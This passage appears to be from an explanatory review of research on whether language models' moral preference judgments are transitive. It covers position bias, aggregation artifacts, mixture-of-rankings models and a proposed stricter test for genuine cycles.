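A strong bias toward one slot could produce such a reversal if the original prompts for block 4 happened to list the acts in roughly the same order as one of Gemini's two rankings.

The paper doesn't establish that this is what happened. It doesn't explain how the researchers decided which act came first in the original order or report how often each model answered "1", and the researchers never changed the labels separately from the order of the acts.

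Some results are also hard to explain if Gemini ignored the acts. In block 5, its ranking in the original order is identical to GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2 changed only two of its 21 verdicts when the order changed. Two unrelated rankings of seven acts would match by chance once in 5,040 times. Either the prompts happened to list the acts in almost that order, or Gemini was responding to the acts, at least in the original order.

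In the original order, Grok ranked the liberty violation above the physical-care violation in block 1 and below it in block 4, and it reversed both verdicts when the order of the acts was swapped. A constant preference for one position could produce this pattern only if the prompts listed the two principles in opposite orders in the two blocks.

A recording error could produce the same pattern. If a program had matched some models' answers from the reversed order to the wrong acts, those models' rankings would be nearly reversed. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and the raw token probabilities should be enough to check.

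### One hierarchy from 12 sets

Many studies of models' moral values report an average over items and prompts. To see how this affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged the model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, such as fairness and physical care, across six blocks and two orders. They then reran the three tests.

All the models except Llama 4 now passed both the majority test and the mixture test, though none passed the 90% test. These four models all ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study with the same seven principles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. Gemini passed the mixture test despite having failed it in all 12 separate sets.

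Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, meaning that the apparent hierarchy comes from the averaging. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the model's separate rankings. (The paper's text names GPT-5.2 here instead of Gemini, but its own tables show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking of block 4.)

However, an exact match is a demanding standard, because seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways. The averaged rankings for DeepSeek and Grok each differ from one of that model's separate rankings only in the order of two neighboring principles. Gemini's differs from its nearest separate ranking on two of the 21 pairs. The averages therefore closely resemble some of the sets. For Gemini and Grok, the bigger problem is that other sets from the same model give nearly the opposite ranking, which the averaged ranking doesn't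 show.

If we average the human wrongness ratings of the six stories for each principle, the order is physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. This agrees with the averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini on 18 of the 21 pairs. So averaging seems to have recovered some real response to the stories, though not necessarily to the principles. Wasson and colleagues point out that people rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. A model that responded only to the severity of each story would therefore also rank physical care above loyalty.

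For Llama 4, by contrast, averaging increased the number of cycles. The model had a ranking in four of its 12 sets and never more than five cycles in any set, but its averaged probabilities contain 11 cycles. That is more than random verdicts would produce and close to the maximum of 14.

### Why averages pass the mixture test so easily

Averaging is especially risky with the mixture test because if two sets of probabilities pass, their average must pass too. Suppose the two sets come from drawing on the same rankings with different weights. Averaging them gives the same probabilities as tossing a coin to decide which weights to use, which is also a way of drawing on rankings. In mathematical terms, the sets that pass form a convex collection.

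A model's choices can fail the transitivity test in both orders even though their average passes. For example, a model might always pick A over B, B over C and C over A in one order, and always make the opposite choices in the other. Each option in a pair then averages 50%, so the cycle disappears.

| | $P_{AB}$ | $P_{BC}$ | $P_{AC}$ | $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}$ | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
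| One order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Fails |
| Other order | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fails |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

The model's choices form a perfect cycle in each order, yet their average fits a mixture of rankings, even though nothing in the model's behavior resembles drawing on rankings. The model passes the test because its opposite answers average to one half, and probabilities near one half easily fit some mixture. With three acts, any rates between one third and two thirds will pass. This may be why Gemini passed after averaging, since its answers in the two orders were often opposite.

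Wasson and colleagues summarize the argument by saying that averaging can create a fit to the mixture test but can't remove one. Averaging is guaranteed to preserve a fit only when every set in the average passes, because a mix of passing and failing sets can produce an average that fails.

Even when every set passes the majority test, their average can fail it. The paper gives an example with three acts. In one set, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, so the ranking is A, B, C. In another, the same rates are 20%, 90% and 0%, so the ranking is B, C, A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle. Averaging can therefore create cycles as well as remove them, which may partly explain Llama 4's 11 cycles.

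### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued about averaging long before anyone tested language models, usually because they suspected it produced false cycles. The basic problem is the Condorcet paradox, which *Extracting preference relations from data* (2025) restates for choice experiments. Even if every person in a sample has transitive preferences, the majority preferences of the whole sample can form a cycle.

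One remedy is to test each person separately, as Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) did in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. That study examined brain activity during supposedly irrational choices and scored participants on an index of intransitivity. Brown and colleagues objected that the index had no basis in a quantitative model of choice. They reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, two ideas that Wasson and colleagues later applied to language models.

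Wasson and colleagues cite as precedent a letter about a perceptual experiment, *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts* (Davis-Stober, Park and colleagues, 2016). The experimenters had reported that people's majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, because the value people put on one option depended on what else was available. Davis-Stober and colleagues replied that combining different types of trial could have produced the violations, and that a model in which each option's value doesn't depend on its competitors might explain the data. They also released the letter's data and code.

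In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, the experimenters Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) thanked their critics for raising a potentially important issue, but called the analysis misleading and presented further evidence for the original finding. The exchange supports the general warning about pooled data better than any particular verdict on that experiment. Wasson and colleagues think that averaging made inconsistent models look rational, which is the opposite of the error Davis-Stober and colleagues suspected, that averaging had made consistent people look irrational.

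Researchers who study people often have to combine trials to estimate a choice probability. A language model's first-token probabilities can be read without repeating trials. Wasson and colleagues are therefore right that averaging is optional here, so using it requires its own justification.

### Is averaging the two orders also a mistake?

Wasson and colleagues extend their warning to any evaluation that pools probabilities across items, prompts or presentation orders before testing for structure. Taken literally, the warning applies to averaging over both orders, which many researchers do to cancel position bias.

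Their results don't support the warning about orders on its own, because they averaged over orders and severity blocks at the same time. Averaging over orders combines two answers to the same question, such as whether cheating at cards is worse than ignoring a curfew, while averaging over blocks combines answers to different questions. The fairness and authority comparison uses cards and a curfew in block 4, but an unfair grade and graffiti on a courthouse in block 1. A model could sensibly judge the fairness violation worse in one block and the authority violation worse in another, and the average would then describe neither judgment.

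Averaging the two orders also gives the right winner for every pair if the model's bias toward a position is equally strong in both orders. No comparable argument exists for averaging over different acts.

The strongest objection is that passing a transitivity test after averaging over both orders doesn't show whether the model already had a ranking or the averaging created one. Xu and colleagues found that asking in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations, but we would expect a reduction in either case. Chawla and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each order separately, though a constant order bias then remains in the answers.

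Brocai and Becker had models compare school texts and found that transitivity violations correlated strongly with order inconsistency across the models (0.928). Gemma-3-4B's verdicts were far less transitive than GPT-5.4-nano's, but its agreement with the human ranking of the texts was not significantly lower. A fitted ranking can therefore contain real information even when many of the verdicts behind it are unstable. Moral questions have no answer key, but human ratings can serve as a rough outside standard.

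### The analysis that would settle it

The missing step is to average the two orders within each block without combining the blocks. For each model and block, a researcher would take the same 21 pairs of acts, average the two probabilities for each pair, and run the three tests on the resulting 30 sets. Averaging the six blocks within each order would isolate the effect of combining blocks. If rankings appeared mainly when the researcher combined blocks, the artifact would come mostly from mixing different acts, not from averaging the two orders.

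In eight cases, the published rankings show that averaging can't have created a ranking, because each order already produced one. These cases are all five of GPT-5.2's blocks in the table of changed verdicts and DeepSeek's blocks 3, 4 and 5. In each block, the two orders disagree at most about acts that are next to each other in the ranking, so the average still forms a ranking whichever act wins each of those comparisons.

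The informative cases are the five combinations of model and block in which the two orders gave nearly opposite rankings, and the eight in which neither order gave a ranking. In the five, all from Gemini, Grok and Llama 4, the averaged ranking depends on small differences in the probabilities. If averaging produced rankings in most of the eight, it would be either removing a bias that had hidden them or creating them from conflicting answers. To find out which, a researcher could present the same acts to the model in a new layout, with different labels or the opposite question, and check whether the averaged ranking predicts the new choices.

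Two of those eight, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, each had a single cycle in block 2, involving the same three acts in both orders. If the cycle runs in the same direction both times, averaging the orders can't remove it, because each of the three majorities is the same in both orders. The paper's table doesn't reliably show the direction, but the probabilities would.

Wasson and colleagues say that all 60 sets of probabilities and the raw token probabilities are publicly available on GitHub, so this analysis requires no new queries to the models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the analysis.

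## Which cycles remain after the controls

A consistent ranking that appears after averaging may be a product of the averaging. Chawla and colleagues instead held the wording and order of each moral question fixed and checked whether any inconsistency remained. They concluded that language models often follow several rankings instead of one.

### Fifty people in front of a car

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on 50 characters from the Moral Machine, such as a male executive or an old woman, some of them crossing against the signal. The models saw two characters at a time, labeled with random letters, and chose which one a runaway car should sacrifice. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in both orders and in four wordings, which differed in phrasing and in whether they gave the model a role to play. The same models also chose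 the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities and the longer-lived of two isotopes.

The researchers measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity instead of counting cycles. They ordered the characters by Borda count, which is a character's average win rate against all the others. (A "win" here means being chosen for sacrifice.) For three characters in the order A, B, C, the violation is

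$$\max\big(\max(P_{AB}, P_{BC}) - P_{AC},\ 0\big)$$

The reported figure is the average violation over all 19,600 triads. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C at rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the violation is 0.2. Rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 give the same violation, but they form a cycle because the model chooses A over C less than half the time. The average therefore measures how much inconsistency there is, but not how much of it consists of cycles.

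Sampling noise produces some violations even in a model with one ranking. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues assumed that an option's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between the two options' Borda counts and never falls as that gap grows. They fitted this curve to the answers, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the simulated violations with the real ones.

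With all wordings and orders pooled, the real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. They were also larger within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, with p-values of 0.05 or less and usually 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 simulations allow. But a significant excess can be tiny, such as 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, compared with 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

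One triad from GPT-OSS 20B is an actual cycle. The model chose to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than the old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

### What could still be bias

Fixing the order doesn't cancel position bias. In each fixed-order test, the character with the lower number always came first or always came second, so every pair followed a single fixed list. With such a list, a constant bias toward one position can produce false cycles.

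The city task partly tests this explanation. Its list runs from the largest city to the smallest, so in one of the two orders a constant pull always favors the larger city. If a model knows which cities are larger, the pull adds the same amount to every correct answer and can't break strong transitivity. But violations appeared in both orders, even for Gemma 4 31B, whose scores closely followed the real populations, so a constant pull is probably not the whole explanation.

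A pull that varies from pair to pair is harder to exclude. It can cause violations within one order. After pooling, it can also break strong transitivity without creating a cycle, as in the earlier example with a pull of 4 on a single pair. Chawla and colleagues describe a version of their test that gives the two orders exactly equal weight, but they report no results for it.

The letters used as labels could also cause the remaining cycles. In the published procedure, the program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. Each character therefore has the same letter in both positions, so neither fixing the order nor averaging over both orders removes a label bias. A bias toward letters earlier in the alphabet would act like the coin toss for each pair in the running example, which produced a cycle a quarter of the time. Here the same cycle would appear in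 every wording and both orders. Chawla and colleagues suggest repeating the test with fixed labels, but didn't do this.

It is reasonable to suspect position bias in models of this size, because *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found it to be pronounced below 32 billion parameters, and six of the seven models are smaller than that. The same study found almost no position bias in models that reason before answering. That is evidence against position bias as the explanation for OLMo 3 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, which both reason and both had large violations. But reasoning doesn't always reduce position bias in small models. When Buchanan and Foster had four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, the estimated position bias grew in three (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, for example) and changed direction in the fourth.

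The athlete triad comes from answers pooled across both option orders, so a position bias of equal strength in both orders can't explain it. A position bias that is stronger in one order, or a preference for certain letters, still could.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. They expect this because millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text that models learn from, and many different people supplied the feedback used in later training.

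Their formula extends Bradley–Terry. If the model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then

$$P_{AB} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{A,k} - \theta_{B,k})\right]$$

Here $\theta_{A,k}$ is A's score in ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of answers that the model picks at random. Some models' responses to hard dilemmas describe the choice as random.

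The researchers counted the rankings using an effective number, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. The table shows the results for the Moral Machine, along with the typical excess violation when wording and order were fixed.

| Model | Effective number of rankings | Excess violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 |
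| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 |

Gemma 4's single ranking spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The human answers, which came from many people, had an effective number of rankings of 2.57. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma 4's. Another, with a weight of 26%, spared doctors and executives over children and pregnant women.

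The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts new answers. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the answers for the held-out pairs. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking for most models and tasks, and its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and the isotopes.

That shows one ranking isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the fitted rankings exist inside the model. The fit uses only the overall win rate for each pair, and each reply compared only one pair, so no reply displayed a ranking. The data also pooled four wordings and two option orders, so some of the fitted rankings could reflect a wording instead of a set of values. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 needs particular caution because the formula allowed at most five rankings and, in the researchers' simulations, recovered five less reliably than smaller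 numbers.

If switching between rankings caused the violations, models with more rankings should also have more violations. But the rank correlation between the table's two columns is about −0.2. This is weak evidence with only seven models, but Gemma 4 has just one ranking, so the mixture clearly doesn't explain its violations.

Several rankings needn't mean several moral outlooks either. OLMo 3 had an effective number of 4.86 rankings on city populations, a question with a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". If a model were confused in the same way about how to compare an athlete with an executive, the result would look like moral pluralism. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing outside the fit has yet confirmed the rankings.

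A more direct test would put several pairs into one conversation. If the model uses one ranking throughout each conversation, its answers should be transitive within a conversation and vary between conversations. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, ran a related test on 12 models choosing between gambles. Showing the models their last ten choices reduced the average number of sets that passed the majority test from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the average that passed the mixture test from 26.4 to 16.7. So a record of earlier choices didn't help these models keep to one ranking, although many of them were small or had no chatbot training.

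### Why the mixture test usually fails

The mixture claim partly conflicts with Wasson and colleagues' finding that only 13 of their 60 sets of answers fit any mixture of rankings. A Bradley–Terry model is one way of drawing rankings at random, so everything Chawla and colleagues' formula can predict would pass the mixture test. The formula therefore can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed.

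But the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Wasson and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Seven acts at a time | 50 characters |
| Models | GPT-5.2 and four others | Seven open-weight models, none in common |
| Answers | First-token probabilities, no reasoning | Sampled replies, some after reasoning |
| Orders | Tested separately | Pooled, along with four wordings |
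| Question | Can any mixture match the rates exactly? | Does a mixture predict better than one ranking? |

A mixture of rankings can easily predict better than a single ranking and still miss the exact rates. Pooling also makes the mixture test easier to pass, because it moves rates toward one half. In Song and colleagues' main experiment, 20 models chose between five gambles at a time, and the researchers averaged the results from the two option orders. The models passed the mixture test on an average of 25.2 of 30 sets at the lowest temperature and 28.1 at the highest. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to probabilities moving toward one half, not to more coherent preferences.

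*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested 28 people on moral choices and found that they pass the test too. Everyone's answers were consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings, though a statistical comparison favored the mixture. But researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, so a test on people has to allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues' test used exact probabilities and allowed for almost no error.

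By the condition given earlier for three acts, the three majorities in a cycle can add up to at most 200% if the answers come from a mixture. Majorities of 60%, 60% and 70% could come from a mixture because they add up to 190%, but majorities of 90%, 90% and 60% could not, since they add up to 240%. The old woman could lose to the athlete almost every time in a mixture, but only if the other two majorities were close to 50%.

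### Different considerations for different pairs

A model can also produce a cycle by applying one fixed rule that uses different considerations for different pairs. In this invented example, the model judges by harm when two acts' harm scores differ by at least 2 points, and by malice otherwise.

| Act | Harm | Malice |
|---|---|---|
| A driver looking at a phone hits a cyclist, who breaks an arm | 3 | 1 |
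| A commuter shoves a stranger, who sprains a wrist | 2 | 2 |
| A neighbor plots for a week to spoil a child's birthday party | 1 | 3 |

Under the rule, the shove is worse than the crash because the harms are close and the shove is more malicious. The party plot is worse than the shove for the same reason. But the crash is worse than the party plot because the difference in harm is large enough to outweigh malice. The rule gives this cycle every time, regardless of option order or labels, so all three majorities are 100%. They add up to 3, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

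Tversky used a rule like this in 1969 to explain cycles in people's choices between gambles, although Regenwetter and colleagues later showed that a mixture of rankings fits the data from many such studies. Song and colleagues gave models the same kind of gambles, including a set that ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone following Tversky's rule picks the larger prize when the chances are nearly equal and the better chance when the chances differ a lot.

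After both orders were averaged, 330 of the 6,000 triads formed a cycle. Of these, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. Random error would favor neither direction in a symmetrical design, so the imbalance suggests a systematic cause. But the triads weren't independent, since each set of gambles appeared in six formats. One model, Qwen 3 30B, also produced 54 of the 222 cycles, and five of the 20 models produced more cycles in the opposite direction.

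The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman could arise if the model used a different criterion for each pair. It might spare the executive over the athlete because of social status, the old woman over the executive because she is more vulnerable, and the athlete over the old woman because he has longer to live. Nobody has tested whether GPT-OSS 20B did this. Xu and colleagues, who found a few violations that order didn't explain, similarly suggest that a judge's criteria may produce a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, when the options are close in quality.

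Some philosophers would not count such a cycle as an error. According to the blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, Larry Temkin argues that moral intuitions are commonly intransitive, so people must give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. The post objects that moral judgments vary too much with who is asked, when and how to reveal such fine detail. This is a good reason to require that a cycle survive changes in the question before anyone builds a theory on it.

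### Noise that similar acts share

Correlated noise can break strong transitivity even if there is only one ranking. The null model assumes that each option's score varies independently, but the scores of similar acts may rise and fall together. If a language model gives more weight to animal suffering in some answers than in others, its scores for kicking a dog and for running over a squirrel will both change.

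Say the average scores are 0.6 for kicking the dog, 0.3 for running over the squirrel and 0 for cheating at cards, each with normally distributed noise of variance 1. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the noise in two scores,

$$P_{AB} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.95 between the two animal cases and 0 for the other pairs, the dog beats the squirrel 83% of the time, because most of the noise cancels. The squirrel beats the cheating 58% of the time, and the dog beats the cheating 66% of the time. These rates fail the strong test because 66% is less than 83%.

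Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from a mixture of rankings. But normally distributed noise can't create a cycle, because the act with the higher average score always wins the majority, whatever the correlation. Such noise could therefore account for much of the measured excess but not for the athlete triad.

### Eight versions of every question

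Published cycle counts often don't rule out several of these explanations. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to start on the one they chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles. But the researchers randomized the positions of the two tasks in each trial and found large position biases in several models, so differences in position bias could explain part of the trend.

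A stricter standard would count a cycle as genuine only if the model prefers the same option in each of the cycle's three pairs under all eight combinations of option order, labels and question polarity.

This rules out the simple biases completely. A model that always picks the same slot or label reverses its verdict when the acts or labels swap, and one that always picks the more vivid act reverses its verdict when the question's polarity changes, so neither passes. Constant pulls also can't create a cycle among the surviving verdicts, just as they can't among pairs that agree in both orders. The earlier cycle that survived averaging because of an unequal pull would fail too, since one of its verdicts changed with the order.

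Chance is very unlikely to produce a false positive. Three pairs in eight versions give 24 verdicts, which a coin-flipping chooser can produce in $2^{24}$ ways. Only two of these are consistent cycles, one in each direction:

$$\frac{2}{2^{24}} = \frac{1}{8{,}388{,}608}$$

That is about once in 8.4 million triads. A test with 50 characters has 19,600 triads, so a model that answered by coin flip would produce a false cycle in only about one test out of 430.

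Each verdict should come from a choice probability or from many replies. If a mixture of rankings produces a cycle with two-thirds majorities, single replies would pass all 24 checks only about once in 17,000 attempts. With 50 replies to each version, or 1,200 in all, the majorities would pass all 24 about three times in four. The researcher could then add the three winning rates. A total clearly above 2 would rule out a mixture and make a rule like the one about harm and malice a more likely explanation.

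No published moral cycle has met this standard. The most promising candidate is the cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 shared in Wasson and colleagues' second block. It involves a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired US general who says publicly that he would never buy an American product. If the one cycle in each of the four sets (two models in two orders) had fallen in a random triad, all four would match once in 42,875 times. But the sets aren't independent, and both models may rate the three acts as about equally wrong. Knowing the direction of the cycles would help, because a constant pull toward one position could cause a cycle in both orders only if the two cycles ran in opposite directions. Even if they run in the same direction, the study covers only two of the eight versions.

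The standard discards close comparisons, as does keeping only the pairs that agree in both orders. In the running example, two of the three pairs would drop out, so the triad couldn't count as a cycle or as a ranking. Real cycles may be most common among these comparisons. The rule about harm and malice produces cycles only among acts that differ slightly in harm, and Xu and colleagues found the most violations among chatbots of similar quality when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

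Finding no genuine cycles means little unless the researcher also reports how many triads could have shown one. If a random half of the 21 pairs among seven acts pass the controls, only about four of the 35 triads will have a usable verdict on all three pairs.
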